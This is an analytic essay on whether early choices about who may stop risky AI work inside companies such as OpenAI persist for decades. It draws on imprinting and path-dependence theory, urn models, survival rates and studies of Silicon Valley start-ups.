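# Do early choices about who controls AI risk inside organizations last for decades?

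## What it means to control AI risk, and what would count as lock-in

Safety authority is the recognized power inside an organization to examine, delay or stop an activity because of its risk. Navies, space agencies and aircraft manufacturers have each had to decide who holds it, and the companies developing the most capable AI systems now face the same decision. An organization's first allocation is its earliest settled assignment of that power to a person, department, committee or board.

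Researchers who study organizations have described many early choices that outlasted the circumstances behind them. If AI companies follow the same pattern, arrangements that small staffs wrote in the early 2020s could still determine who may stop a dangerous system in the 2040s. Otherwise, someone can correct a poor initial allocation of authority later, perhaps without much difficulty. Telling which is the case requires careful definitions of "authority" and "lasting", because people use both words loosely.

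### Five powers in one release decision

In August 2026, OpenAI was testing an unreleased model named Astra. The results suggested that Astra might find unknown security flaws in many well-defended systems and write working attacks on them without human guidance, an ability OpenAI classes as "Critical". On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company wrote that it could not rule out the Critical level and was pausing internal work on Astra that fell short of stricter security requirements. By 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it had concluded that Astra did reach that level and that its safeguards were now sufficient for release. Two days later, in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, Axios (2026) reported that a limited set of organizations would get the model first.

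Somebody stopped something here, and somebody later let it go ahead. OpenAI wrote "we" throughout both posts and named no decision-maker.

The company's written rules, in an appendix to the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, are more informative. They divide five separate powers among an internal panel called the Safety Advisory Group, the chief executive (or someone the chief executive designates) and the board of directors.

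| Power | What its holder can do | Holder under OpenAI's 2025 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing the evidence | Read the test results and ask for more | Safety Advisory Group; the board's safety committee can also require reports |
| Recommending a stop | Argue for delay or stronger safeguards | Safety Advisory Group |
| Ordering a stop | Halt the activity, whatever others advise | Chief executive or designee |
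| Overruling a stop | Reverse the order so that work resumes | Board of directors |
| Appointing or dismissing the objector | Choose, renew or remove the person who says no | Chief executive or designee, for members of the advisory group |

A stop right is the power to order a stop, and the advisory group does not have one. Under the rules, leadership can decide without the group, which has no ability to "filibuster". Its members serve one-year terms, and the leadership whose launches they review decides whether to reappoint them. A chief executive who dislikes an adviser's objections can therefore wait for the term to end instead of dismissing the adviser. The board can cancel a stop, or impose one after the chief executive has approved a launch.

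*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) stresses the difference between stopping an activity and recommending a stop, and its definition of control excludes warning, auditing and advising. It also proposes a simple test of a supervisor's independence, which is who can fire them. Both points seem right, but a formal right to stop an activity can have less effect than it appears to. One of the paper's examples is FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, which had broad powers over Credit Suisse and voiced concerns for years, but never used the strongest of those powers before the bank collapsed in 2023. An adviser whom the chief executive always heeds may have more effect than a regulator who never acts. Only a real dispute therefore shows who can stop an activity in practice, which may differ from who is allowed to under the written rules.

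### When authority moves and when only a title changes

A reallocation is a later transfer of safety authority to a different holder. It requires a change in who holds at least one of three of the five powers, which are the power to order a stop, to overrule one, or to appoint and dismiss the objector. A new committee that reads test results and gives advice may do a lot of good, but it isn't a reallocation because it spreads evidence and recommendations more widely without changing who decides.

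This matters because the visible changes in AI companies are mostly changes of team, title and committee. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, August 2026) describes a dispute over one such change. The *Financial Times* had reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July, and OpenAI replied that the team remained. In the first version of OpenAI's framework, that team researched, tested for and forecast risks, and reported to the Safety Advisory Group. If the newspaper was right, disbanding the team would have disrupted the supply of evidence, which could be serious, but it would not have moved the stop right, because under the published rules the team never held it.

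Other cases are harder to classify. OpenAI's May 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework* makes the directors of the company's Irish subsidiary responsible for overseeing the most serious risks "for EU purposes", and refers back to the 2025 appendix for deployment decisions. A second board therefore now has a formal role. The framework does not specify whether those directors could keep a model out of Europe against the wishes of the American parent, and outsiders are unlikely to find out until the two boards disagree.

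Job titles are generally a poor guide to who controls AI risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of twelve companies' published rules, found that ten of them scored at least half marks for their procedures for deciding whether to proceed with a model. The rules were much vaguer about who owned the risk, and only Microsoft explicitly designated risk owners. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has a Responsible Scaling Officer, but its rules did not specify whether that officer owns the company's AI risks or advises the people who do.

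### Imprinting, path dependence and shared birth years

The main theory of why early choices last is imprinting. In their 2013 review, *Imprinting*, Christopher Marquis and András Tilcsik define it by three parts. An organization has a sensitive period, a short time when it is unusually easy to shape. During this period, it takes on features that reflect its surroundings. Those features then persist despite large changes in the surroundings.

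All three parts have to be present. A laboratory might write its first safety rules when its models are weak, its staff is small and no law applies to it. Those rules might make safety staff advisers to the chief executive, as is common at the time. If the laboratory still works that way after its models have become dangerous and governments have begun to regulate them, imprinting is a plausible explanation. If nothing important has changed around the laboratory, the stability of its rules is not evidence of imprinting, because the original causes are still present.

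Founding is the obvious sensitive period, and much of the literature has concentrated on it since 1965, when the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe suggested reasons why founding-era features persist. Marquis and Tilcsik allow for later sensitive periods, such as a merger or a stock market listing. If a company reassigns its stop right when it goes public and then leaves it alone for twenty years, that counts against the persistence of the founding choice but in favor of imprinting. Allowing later periods also makes it tempting to call any moment of change a sensitive period after the fact, which would make the theory impossible to refute. It is safer to pick the period by an outside event with a known date. Anthropic is preparing a public listing, which may soon provide such an event.

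Path dependence is a different process with a similar result. Early steps make further steps in the same direction more likely, because each adds to the advantage of the next. Sydow, Schreyögg and Koch (2009), in *Organizational Path Dependence*, counted more than eighty papers in three leading journals between 1995 and 2008 that referred to the idea, and complained that most researchers used it as a loose label for any influence of the past. Their own version has three phases. At first the organization has a broad but limited range of choices, and nobody can predict which one will matter. Then a decision sets off a self-reinforcing process that narrows the range. In the last phase one pattern dominates, and even newcomers have to adopt it.

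An imprinted pattern is present from the beginning, whereas a path-dependent one develops as an unintended result of later steps. For example, a chief executive might make all release decisions. If the founders set things up that way because every start-up they knew did so, and the arrangement stayed, that is imprinting. If nobody assigned the decision, but each launch that went through the chief executive's office made it easier to send the next one there, that is path dependence. To counter an imprint, one would want to act during the sensitive period, whereas a path-dependent pattern can still be changed for as long as the self-reinforcing process is weak.

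Marquis and Tilcsik also distinguish imprinting from similarity among organizations of the same age. Several AI companies have safety advisers who report to executives. The companies might have adopted this arrangement because of conditions they shared when they were young, but they might equally have copied one another last year or be answering the same regulators today. OpenAI wrote its 2026 governance framework to satisfy a California statute and a European code of practice, which apply to old and new companies alike. If a much older company under the same rules has the same arrangement, the year of founding probably explains little.

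### A test for lock-in

Lock-in is a state in which an arrangement persists although a better one is known, because changing it costs too much or those who could change it will not. Three conditions have to hold before the word applies:

- The arrangement has outlasted the reasons for which the organization adopted it.
- People in a position to compare know of a better alternative.
- Attempts to change the arrangement fail, or succeed briefly and then revert.

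An arrangement that lasts because it works is not locked in, however old it is. If nobody has tried to change one, there is no evidence of lock-in either, because a rule can survive for thirty years through indifference and the first serious challenge might quickly end it.

This test is stricter than the one in the path dependence literature. Sydow and colleagues require only potential inefficiency, reasoning that an organization unable to adopt better alternatives will eventually need one. Other theorists leave efficiency out of the definition. The stricter test is preferable for safety authority because the practical worry is that people will see a better arrangement and be unable to get it.

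Deciding what is "better" is the weakest point of the test. As Sydow and colleagues point out, calling an arrangement inefficient always implies a standard of comparison, which depends on whose perspective one takes. Giving a chief executive sole power to stop a release may be excellent for speed but bad for catching errors, so investors and safety staff could disagree about whether the same company is stuck. Any claim of lock-in should therefore name its standard. The standard here is whether the arrangement lets someone stop a dangerous activity in time, without stopping so many harmless ones that people learn to work around it.

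Lock-in also comes in degrees. The standard example of an extreme case is the QWERTY keyboard, which no single firm could dislodge. In a company's hierarchy, a superior can order people to stop repeating a bad pattern, so Sydow and colleagues describe organizational lock-in as a corridor that leaves some room for variation. But that remedy works only if a superior wants the change. When the pattern is the chief executive's own power to decide, the chief executive is best placed to order a change but would lose power by doing so.

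On this test, OpenAI's arrangement shows only a little persistence. The company set up the Safety Advisory Group as an advisory body when it first published the framework in December 2023. The group was still advisory in April 2025, and the governance framework of May 2026 relied on the same appendix. Critics have proposed alternatives with real power to call a stop, but there is no public record of a serious attempt to give the group that power, so the third condition remains untested. The arrangement may not last much longer. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company was revising the framework in August 2026.

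### A record sheet for cases

Histories of safety authority cover very different organizations and tend to read as stories of reform or failure. Recording the same five entries for each one makes them comparable. The example in the right-hand column is a recent change at OpenAI. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced that four outside organizations, including METR and Apollo Research, would evaluate OpenAI's models and safeguards from inside the company.

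| Entry | What to write down | Example: outside assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| First allocation | Who held which powers at the start, and from what date | Internal advisory group from December 2023, advising leadership and the board |
| Prompt | The accident, law, merger or dispute that led to the change | Public debate in September 2026 about the pace of AI development |
| Who forced it | The person or body without whom it would not have happened | Apparently no outside authority; the chief executive committed to it after Anthropic's did |
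| Powers that moved | Which of the five changed hands, and for which activities | Seeing the evidence, now shared with outsiders |
| Duration | How long the change held, and whether it reverted | Under one month by early December 2026 |

The entry for powers needs the most care because the rights to stop a release, a training run and internal use are separate, and one person may hold only one of them. During the Astra episode, OpenAI held back some large training runs and resumed one of them on 28 August, before it released the model. In the example, access to evidence has widened, which could be valuable. The change would become a reallocation if the assessors could halt a run or were chosen by somebody other than OpenAI's management.

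The duration entry helps prevent a different mistake. Organizations publicize reforms more than they publicize abandoning them, so a historian who read only the announcement would count a reform as evidence against lock-in. If the change reverted after two years, it should count as evidence for lock-in.

### Why AI laboratories cannot yet settle the question

DeepMind, now part of Google, was founded in 2010, OpenAI in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021. Their formal rules about who may stop a model are newer, and OpenAI's are three years old.

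Three years without a change is weak evidence that an allocation of safety authority will last for decades. Imagine two kinds of organization, one where safety authority has a 5% chance of moving to a different holder each year and one where it has a 20% chance. If these rates stay constant, the first allocation lasts three years in 86% of the slow-changing organizations and 51% of the fast-changing ones. Seeing one laboratory go three years without a change therefore favors the lower rate by less than two to one. The first allocation lasts thirty years in 21% of the slow-changing organizations and about 0.1% of the fast-changing ones, so a single organization that went that long without a change would favor the lower rate by more than a hundred to one.

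Watching more laboratories adds less evidence than their number suggests, because they are not independent. They hire from one another, are subject to the same laws and read each other's safety rules. If five laboratories were independent, three quiet years at each would favor the slow rate by about thirteen to one, which would be good evidence. But even good evidence about the rate in the first three years cannot show whether it later falls as habits harden, or jumps when a founder leaves or a disaster occurs.

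Calendar time may be the wrong measure, because imprinting is about persistence through change, and AI companies have been through more change in three years than many firms see in twenty. An allocation of authority that survives several upheavals has passed a real test. But some of the events that most often disturb an organization, such as a founder's departure, take time to happen. Demis Hassabis, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei each helped found the laboratory they now lead, so we can't yet tell from these three laboratories whether a founder's allocation of authority lasts after the founder leaves.

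## Models of why an early allocation lasts or fades

Predictions of what AI laboratories will do over decades have to come from general models of how organizations persist and change. In some models, an early choice about safety authority becomes harder to undo over time, while in others it lasts only as long as the problem that prompted it.

### Stinchcombe's reasons and structural inertia

In a 1965 essay, Arthur Stinchcombe gave three reasons why an organization might keep its founding structure. The structure may still be the best one for its purpose. Tradition, vested interests and an ideology that justifies the structure may protect it. Or the organization may face so little competition that it can survive with an inferior structure.

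All three could apply to a laboratory whose chief executive decides on releases. The chief executive might be the best person to decide. Either way, executives who have built careers on making these decisions would probably defend the arrangement, as would staff who believe that quick, centralized decisions made the company successful. Competition puts only weak pressure on companies to fix poor safety arrangements, because a company can go many years without an accident that exposes them.

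In 1984 the sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman proposed a more general explanation, structural inertia. Customers, investors and courts favor organizations that perform reliably and can account for what they did. Reliability requires people to follow the same procedures from day to day, which makes those procedures hard to change. Hannan and Freeman expected inertia to grow with an organization's age and size, and to be strongest in a few core features, including the form of authority. On their theory, a stop right should therefore move much less often than the committees and job titles around it. They also treated inertia as relative to the pace of outside events. A company that reassigns safety authority every five years could still be inert by this standard if the dangers it faces change every six months.

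Inertia can also spread through a population of organizations by selection. Hannan, Pòlos and Carroll (2004), in *The evolution of inertia*, derived a theorem that the median level of inertia in a closed population rises over time. This can happen without any single organization becoming more rigid. Selection favors inertia more strongly where organizations are intricate and their structure is opaque. There are too few leading AI companies, and too few have failed, for selection to have had much effect on them yet. The theorem is more useful for interpreting historical evidence, because a sample of fifty-year-old firms will overrepresent firms that seldom reorganize.

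### How decisions attract more decisions

Structural inertia affects every organization and comes from deliberate efforts to be reliable. Path dependence is rarer and unintended. Economists first modeled it in markets. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, imagined people choosing in turn between two technologies, each of which improves as more people adopt it. Half of them prefer one technology and half the other, and they arrive in random order. If one technology gets far enough ahead by luck, every later newcomer chooses it, even those who would have preferred its rival (*Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*). The winner need not be the better technology, and ordinary taxes or subsidies will not easily dislodge it. In most statistical processes, small accidents cancel out over time, but *On Competing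 Technologies and Historical Small Events*, an earlier paper by Arthur, showed that here they "are not always averaged away".

The same model applies to two teams in a laboratory. Suppose staff can take each risk question to a safety team or a product team. Half prefer each team, but everyone switches once the other team has handled five more questions than the one they prefer. The lead changes randomly until one team is five ahead, which takes 25 questions on average. After that, the leading team gets every question. If preferences are twice as strong, so that staff switch only at a lead of ten, it takes 100 questions on average.

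It's less obvious that a decisive event inside an organization would be a matter of luck. Sydow and colleagues point to the victory of the VHS video format over Sony's Beta, in which the crucial step was a deliberate agreement between Matsushita, the company behind VHS, and the major Hollywood studios. They still count such cases as path-dependent, because the people who took the first step could not know where it would lead. They identify four mechanisms that could build up a lead within one organization:

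- Learning effects: people get better at what they do repeatedly. A team that rules on releases learns which test results matter and which excuses to distrust. Expertise gathers around whoever decides, even if it was somewhere else at the start.
- Coordination effects: a rule becomes more useful as more people follow it. *Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia article on economic history, gives the example of railway gauges, which are worth more to a railway when more connecting lines use the same one. In a laboratory, engineers might time training runs to fit the decision-maker's weekly meeting, and lawyers might write contracts that name the decision-maker.
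- Complementarity effects: practices that fit together are worth more as a set, so changing one of them spoils the others.
- Adaptive expectation effects: people support what they expect others to support. If staff expect the chief executive to settle every dispute in the end, they have little reason to take one to the safety committee, which then settles few disputes.

Complementarity may be the most important of the four once an arrangement is established. *On the Theory of Organizational Path Dependence* (Sydow, Schreyögg and Koch, 2020) describes a case study by Blagoev and Schreyögg of an organization with extremely long working hours. Recruitment, project prices and the timing of internal meetings had all adjusted to the long hours, and each adjustment made shorter hours harder to introduce. Moving a stop right to a new holder could be similarly difficult, because budgets, reporting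 lines and hiring criteria would still fit the old one.

Paul Pierson, a political scientist who brought Arthur's ideas into the study of politics, added another mechanism, in which people with authority can use it to rewrite the rules in their own favor. Whoever holds safety authority may decide what counts as a reportable risk, which results reach the board and, as at OpenAI, who sits on the review panel. Sydow and colleagues accept that power can entrench itself but do not consider this path dependence, because one side has the advantage from the start.

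Their objection matters in practice because giving others some of the release decisions early on should weaken a chief executive's control over releases if that control grew out of habit. If the control rests on the power to hire and fire, the change will achieve little until somebody takes that power away.

Even a habit may survive a boss's order to change it. Petermann, Schreyögg and Fürstenau tested such orders against a self-reinforcing process in a 2019 computer simulation. The orders prevailed at first, but their influence faded, and the process still ended in lock-in. A simulation can show only that this is possible, and real bosses can repeat an order or fire people who ignore it. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that a chief executive can always fix a bad early allocation later.

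### An urn full of past decisions

The Pólya urn shows how much the first few decisions can matter. An urn contains one white ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same color, and repeats this many times. If white balls stand for risk decisions by the safety team and black balls for those by the product team, each new decision goes to a team with a probability equal to its share of past decisions.

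With one ball each, the teams are equally likely to win the first draw. If the safety team wins it, its share rises from 1/2 to 2/3, or about 67%. If the teams had ten balls each, the same win would raise its share from 10/20 to 11/21, or about 52%.

The long-run effect is larger. Starting from one ball each, the safety team is equally likely to win zero, one or two of the first two decisions, with probability one third for each (winning both, for example, has probability 1/2 × 2/3). After any number of draws, every possible number of safety-team wins is still equally likely, so the team's long-run share is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 100%. If the safety team wins the first draw, the urn stands at two to one and the team's long-run share *x* follows a Beta(2,1) distribution, which has density 2*x*. The probability that the share ends up above one half is then 1 − (1/2)²,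 or 75%, up from 50% before the draw. With ten balls each in the urn, the same win would raise that probability only to about 59%.

If a laboratory instead tossed a fair coin for every decision, early results would not affect later ones. A safety team that got the first of 100 decisions would have an expected share of 50.5% of all 100, compared with 67% in the urn model.

In the urn model, an early lead persists on average but does not grow. If a team's attraction grows faster than its number of past decisions (with the square of that number, say), one team eventually gets every further decision, as in Arthur's model. If it grows more slowly, the early lead disappears as the shares drift back toward one half. The result therefore depends heavily on the strength of the reinforcement, which seems very hard to estimate for safety decisions without detailed internal records.

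Even those records of who decided what, however long, couldn't show whether early decisions caused the later ones or a tendency fixed at the founding caused them all. A second laboratory, where past decisions have no effect, could have begun with a fixed tendency to send a certain percentage of decisions to the safety team, with every percentage equally likely. Its sequences of decisions would have exactly the same probabilities as those from the urn. Finding out which explanation is right would require seeing whether later decisions follow when an outside event diverts some earlier ones.

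The urn model is unrealistic in at least two ways. It gives every decision the same weight, although one disaster could matter more than fifty routine launches. It also assumes that reinforcement starts with the first draw, which Sydow and colleagues regard as a convenience of the formal model. A real organization might run for years before a self-reinforcing process begins, and in 2020 they knew of no simulation of how one starts.

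### What "decades" means in numbers

None of these models specifies how many years an early allocation lasts. Estimating that requires the reallocation rate, which is the yearly probability that safety authority moves to a different holder. If the rate is constant at *r*, the chance that a first allocation survives *t* years is (1 − *r*)^*t*.

| Reallocation rate | Survives 10 years | Survives 20 years | Survives 40 years | Time until half have moved |
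|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | 82% | 67% | 45% | about 34 years |
| 5% a year | 60% | 36% | 13% | about 14 years |
| 10% a year | 35% | 12% | 1.5% | about 7 years |

If authority has a 5% chance of moving each year, only about a third of first allocations would last two decades. For most of them to last that long, the annual rate would have to be below about 3.4%, or an average of one move in roughly thirty years. The claim that early choices last for decades therefore requires authority to move quite rarely.

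The rate may not be constant, since structural inertia and path dependence both imply that it falls as an organization gets older or makes more decisions. Suppose it is 10% a year for the first five years and 2% a year afterwards. Then 44% of first allocations survive twenty years, and one that has survived five years has a 74% chance of surviving the next fifteen. If the rate stayed at 10%, that chance would be 21%. So whether the rate falls matters more for long-range predictions than its level in the first few years.

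The average rate at which organizations change their first allocation can fall over time even if each organization's own rate stays constant. Suppose half of a group have a 2% chance of changing it each year and half have a 10% chance. The average starts at 6% a year. After twenty years, most of the organizations with the higher rate have changed their first allocation, and the average among those that haven't is about 3.2%. This drop could be mistaken for evidence that authority becomes harder to move with time. One way to avoid this mistake is to study organizations that have moved safety authority several times and check whether the intervals between moves get longer within the same organization.

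### Power that follows the most pressing problem

A rival group of theories predicts that authority moves when the organization's problems change, however old the arrangement is. In 1971, David Hickson and four colleagues argued that a department gains power by coping with an uncertainty that matters to the others, if few others can do the job and much of the organization's work depends on it. The sociologist Michel Crozier had already described an example in French tobacco factories, where machine breakdowns were the one event that managers could not predict. The maintenance workers who could repair the machines had far more influence than their rank suggested.

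Gerald Salancik and Jeffrey Pfeffer applied a similar idea to money and found that the best predictor of an academic department's power in a university was the proportion of outside grants and contracts it brought in. Power also helped strong departments obtain larger shares of the internal budget.

If authority works this way in AI companies, a first allocation should not last long. Researchers might have the most influence while nobody knows whether the models will work, lawyers when a company prepares for a stock market listing, and security staff after a break-in. If a safety team prevents accidents for ten years, the danger may look less pressing, and the team could lose influence as a result.

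But Pfeffer and Salancik noted that a dominant group can entrench itself by writing procedures and designing information systems that limit the power of others. They proposed measuring entrenchment by how large a problem must become before the organization responds. Warren Boeker later looked for entrenchment more directly by comparing the power of departments in semiconductor companies with their position at founding.

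*Bringing Politics Back In* (Levinthal and Pham, 2024) combines the two tendencies in a simulation of a company whose divisions serve different markets. A division's power depends on its contribution to profit. A coalition of powerful divisions sets a strategy that favors the coalition's members and so makes them stronger. The other divisions adapt their policies to the strategy and may eventually support it, even if a different one would have suited them better. But when the market changes, profits shift between divisions and a new coalition can take over.

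Levinthal and Pham compared this company with one whose leader has limited understanding but tries to choose the best strategy for everybody. When conflict between the divisions' goals was low or moderate, the company run by self-interested coalitions adapted sooner. A small shift in relative power was enough to replace the coalition, whereas the leader changed course only once the strategy was clearly bad for the company as a whole. When conflict was severe, entrenchment outweighed this advantage and coalition politics slowed adaptation.

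This model is about business strategy, and it fits a safety team badly because the team earns no profit of its own. Under the model, such a team would gain power only when a law, an accident or an important customer makes safety valuable to the company. The conflict between launching an AI model and delaying it can also be severe, and Levinthal and Pham find that power prevents change when conflict is severe. So the result is only mildly encouraging for anyone who hopes office politics will correct a bad first allocation.

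### Slow change under an unchanged rule

In all of these models, authority either stays or moves. In 2010, James Mahoney and Kathleen Thelen, who study political institutions, argued that rules often change a lot without a clear break. They described three gradual processes of change, as well as the outright replacement of one rule by another.

In layering, people add new rules alongside the old ones. A company might leave the right to order a stop with its chief executive but add a board committee and, later, outside assessors. These new bodies initially take no authority from the chief executive, but they could acquire some after a crisis.

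Drift happens when people leave a rule alone while its effect changes. A minimum wage that nobody adjusts for inflation is a standard example. Similarly, a safety committee might have the right to stop public releases. If the company comes to use its most dangerous systems only internally, the committee keeps that right but loses most of its control over the danger.

In conversion, people put an existing rule to a new use. For example, a head of security who has the power to block software that leaks customer data could start using that same power to block AI models that are dangerous for other reasons.

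Mahoney and Thelen expected the type of change to depend on who can block reform and how much room the rules leave for interpretation. Layering and drift are more likely when opponents have a strong veto, because neither requires repealing the old rule. Vague rules make drift and conversion more likely. A chief executive who benefits from the current arrangement has something close to a veto, so layering and drift are probably the types to watch for in AI companies.

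The survival arithmetic also misses drift. A historian who counted reallocations would record decades of stability for the committee in the example, even though it had lost most of its control. The count should be paired with a second measure, such as the proportion of dangerous activities that the stop right covers each year.

### The objection that old arrangements are usually good ones

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis doubt that harmful lock-in is common. In 1990 they challenged its most famous example, the QWERTY keyboard. They argued that the evidence favoring the rival Dvorak layout was poor, and that some of it came from tests that probably involved August Dvorak himself.

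Liebowitz and Margolis (1995) separated three situations that people tend to confuse. In the first, early events determine the outcome, but the outcome is as good as any other. In the second, a choice was sensible given what people knew and looks regrettable only in hindsight. In the third, people could have recognized and achieved something better but did not, and only then does path dependence cause a real inefficiency. Liebowitz and Margolis thought this third case was rare, because whoever fixed such a mistake could profit from doing so. An arrangement that has lasted thirty years is therefore more likely to work well enough, or to cost more to replace than the change would be worth.

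One reply is that an arrangement can be efficient for years and then become inefficient. Sydow and colleagues call this a rationality shift and mention Polaroid and Kodak, whose established capabilities served them well until digital photography arrived. Liebowitz and Margolis could answer that nobody foresaw the change, so the original choice was not a mistake. That may be a fair judgment of the people who made the choice, but an organization that can no longer change is still left with an inefficient arrangement.

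Another reply is that the corrective forces they rely on are weak inside organizations. Pierson argued that political institutions operate in a "far, far murkier environment" than markets, with vague goals and uncertain links between actions and results. Safety authority is an extreme case. Suppose one arrangement leads to a disaster in 1% of years and a better one in 0.5%. After twenty years, about 82% of companies with the worse arrangement and 90% with the better one will have had no disaster, so competition would hardly favor the better one. Much of the harm would also fall on outsiders, so a company that fixed the problem would get only part of the benefit.

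By contrast, a company notices within weeks when a safety review delays a product. Competition should therefore be reasonably good at removing arrangements that are too slow, but poor at removing ones that are too lax. The efficiency argument has some force when a strict stop right has survived decades of commercial pressure, but much less when a permissive one has.

### Observations that would separate the models

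All of these theories can explain why a stop right has stayed with the same holder for twenty years. Their predictions differ more when something disrupts the arrangement.

| Observation | Results that favor different models |
|---|---|
| A new kind of danger becomes the most pressing one | If authority moves to the people who understand it, departmental power theory gains. If the old holder takes over the new danger as well, inertia or entrenchment gains. |
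| Two laboratories of the same age and size have made 20 and 200 release decisions | If authority is harder to move in the busier one, path dependence gains. If the difficulty is the same, inertia based on age and size gains. |
| The size of the accident needed to move authority, compared over time | If it grows, the arrangement is hardening. If it stays the same, a constant reallocation rate is more plausible. |
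| A better arrangement becomes known and cheap to adopt | If old and new organizations both adopt it quickly, the efficiency objection gains. If attempts to adopt it fail mainly in older organizations, lock-in gains. |
| The written rule stays the same for decades | If it covers a shrinking proportion of dangerous activities, drift is at work, and the apparent stability is misleading. |

Temporary absences would be especially useful for distinguishing an imprint from path dependence, because they divert decisions for reasons unrelated to safety. Suppose the head of a product team who usually rules on risk questions goes on leave, and the safety team handles the next ten. If the founding imprint determines who decides, later questions should go back to the product team as soon as its head returns. In the urn model, the safety team keeps some of them, and it keeps more if the laboratory had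 made few decisions before the absence. If the safety team had made two of the previous ten decisions, its share rises from 20% to 60%. If it had made 40 of the previous 200, its share rises to only 24%.

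## Studies that follow young companies from their founding

Researchers can record how a company started and check whether that predicts what it looks like later. Several teams have done this with young technology companies, and their results seem to conflict. In Silicon Valley, founders' ideas about how to run a company predicted how its management was structured years later. In a group of European start-ups, nearly all the early arrangements had disappeared within three years. Much of the apparent conflict arises because the teams measured different things.

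### The Stanford project and its founders

The Stanford Project on Emerging Companies began in 1994. Baron, Burton and Hannan (1996) describe the sample in *The Road Taken*. They used two commercial databases to identify 676 technology companies with headquarters in Silicon Valley that were no more than ten years old and had at least ten employees. They excluded subsidiaries and foreign-owned companies. They approached 250 of the 676, and 100 agreed to take part. The median company was under six years old, and 47 of the 100 already had a hundred or more employees. According to lecture slides at MIT OpenCourseWare, the researchers revisited these companies in 1996, recruited a second group in 1995 and began revisiting that group in 1997.

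The interviewers asked each founder whether they had started with "an organizational model or blueprint in mind", and asked each current chief executive a matching question about the present. About two thirds of the founders could describe some kind of blueprint, and almost half had a very clear one. Some named a company they had wanted to copy or avoid. One founder dismissed the idea, pointing out that Hewlett-Packard wrote down its celebrated principles twenty years after it started.

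Founders did not pick their model from a list. The researchers read the transcripts afterwards and found that the answers differed on three points:

- What would keep employees at the company: a family-like bond, interesting work, or money.
- How to choose employees: for skills the company needed at once, for long-term potential, or for how well they would fit in.
- How to control the work: through colleagues and a shared culture, through professional standards, or through formal procedures.

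*The Company They Keep* (Burton, 2001) used the enlarged sample of 173 companies and added a fourth kind of control, direct oversight by the boss, which made 36 combinations possible. Of the 154 companies that Burton could classify, 88 fell into five of these combinations, and another 64 differed from one of the five on a single point. The table lists the five, and its last column is an inference about which first allocation of the stop right would suit each model, because nobody asked these founders about safety.

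| Founder's model | Companies (of 154) | How the founder meant to control work | Who might get the stop right (inference) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 50 | Colleagues and shared culture | The project team, by agreement |
| Star | 13 | Professional standards | The senior researcher on the project |
| Commitment | 11 | Colleagues and shared culture | The whole group, by consensus |
| Bureaucracy | 8 | Formal procedures | A named officer or committee with written criteria |
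| Autocracy | 6 | Direct oversight | The chief executive |

Baron and colleagues give several reasons why these choices come in bundles. One is that the choices complement each other, so a company that spends heavily on training gains more from screening applicants carefully. Employees also learn what a company expects of them more easily if all its policies follow the same idea. And people bring expectations from elsewhere, so a company that calls itself a family will find it awkward to treat its staff as interchangeable. If this is right, an officer with a personal veto would be out of place in a company that settles everything else by consensus. Colleagues might gradually come to treat the veto as advice, even if none of them opposed safety.

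The variety among founders also helps to separate imprinting from the general resemblance among companies of the same age. The Stanford companies all started in one region between 1982 and 1994, under the same laws and with access to the same investors and lawyers. Their founders still held different models, so shared surroundings cannot explain later differences between the companies. However, this design tests the influence of founders rather than that of the founding environment, which matters more in the original theory of imprinting.

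### What the founder's model predicted

In the first hundred companies, the founder's model helped predict which personnel policies and documents a company adopted and when, and how soon it appointed its first full-time human resources manager. That appointment is probably the project's nearest equivalent to appointing a first head of safety, because both are specialist posts outside the main business that founders can put off for years.

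In *Building the iron cage*, Baron et al. (1999) studied managerial intensity, which is roughly how much management and administration a company has for its size. Companies whose founders had a bureaucratic model later became more heavily managed than otherwise similar companies, especially those whose founders had a commitment model. Deliberate choices were not the only early influence, since companies with a higher proportion of women on staff in the first year became less bureaucratic.

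In the most telling result, reported in AcaWiki's summary of *Building the iron cage*, the founder's model predicted managerial intensity better than the current chief executive's model did. If structure simply followed the wishes of whoever runs the company, the current chief executive's model should have been the better predictor. This supports the view that a first allocation of control can outlast the person who made it, at least for a few years.

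It is harder to tell how large these effects are. The summary gives a number only for the gender result, in which companies with 25% more women had about 80% as much managerial intensity. A company that would otherwise have had ten managers would then have eight, a noticeable difference but far from lock-in. This figure needs some caution because the summary wrongly describes the sample as companies founded by Stanford graduates. The comparison between bureaucratic and commitment founders also has few clear cases. In Burton's count, only eight companies exactly matched the bureaucratic type and eleven the commitment type, so the result depends heavily on how the researchers sorted the near matches.

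Some companies changed their founder's model. In *Labor Pains*, Baron, Hannan and Burton (2001) had enough of these cases to measure how such changes affected staff turnover.

### First posts and the people who first hold them

Founders also decide which specialized senior posts exist, such as heads of finance, marketing and engineering. *Founding the Future* (2008), by Christine Beckman and Diane Burton, follows top management teams from a company's founding to its stock market listing. Companies that began with a narrow range of these posts were less likely to develop a complete set later. Founding teams with narrow experience also struggled to add expertise that none of their members had.

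Companies that started with a fuller set of management posts were likely to go public sooner, but having the posts did not make up for a lack of experience. Companies whose founders had broad experience obtained venture capital sooner, regardless of who was on the management team by then. Companies with both advantages reached these milestones faster than companies with neither.

This led Beckman and Burton to doubt the value of placeholders, which are posts that founders create and fill temporarily, intending to bring in someone with more relevant experience later. They concluded that using them is "not obviously a path by which to succeed". Their caution is appropriate, because evidence that companies with both posts and experience do better than companies with neither does not show that a placeholder is worse than no post.

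The study did not cover safety posts, so applying its findings to a first head of safety is inference. A laboratory that creates the post early should be more likely to have a safety executive years later than one that waits. But if its founders are all machine-learning researchers, they may have difficulty recruiting someone who has managed risk in aviation or nuclear power, because nobody on the hiring team has that expertise. The most doubtful plan is to give a junior colleague the title until someone more experienced can take over. The study measured success by funding and public listing, and a head of safety who often uses a stop right might well slow a company's progress toward both.

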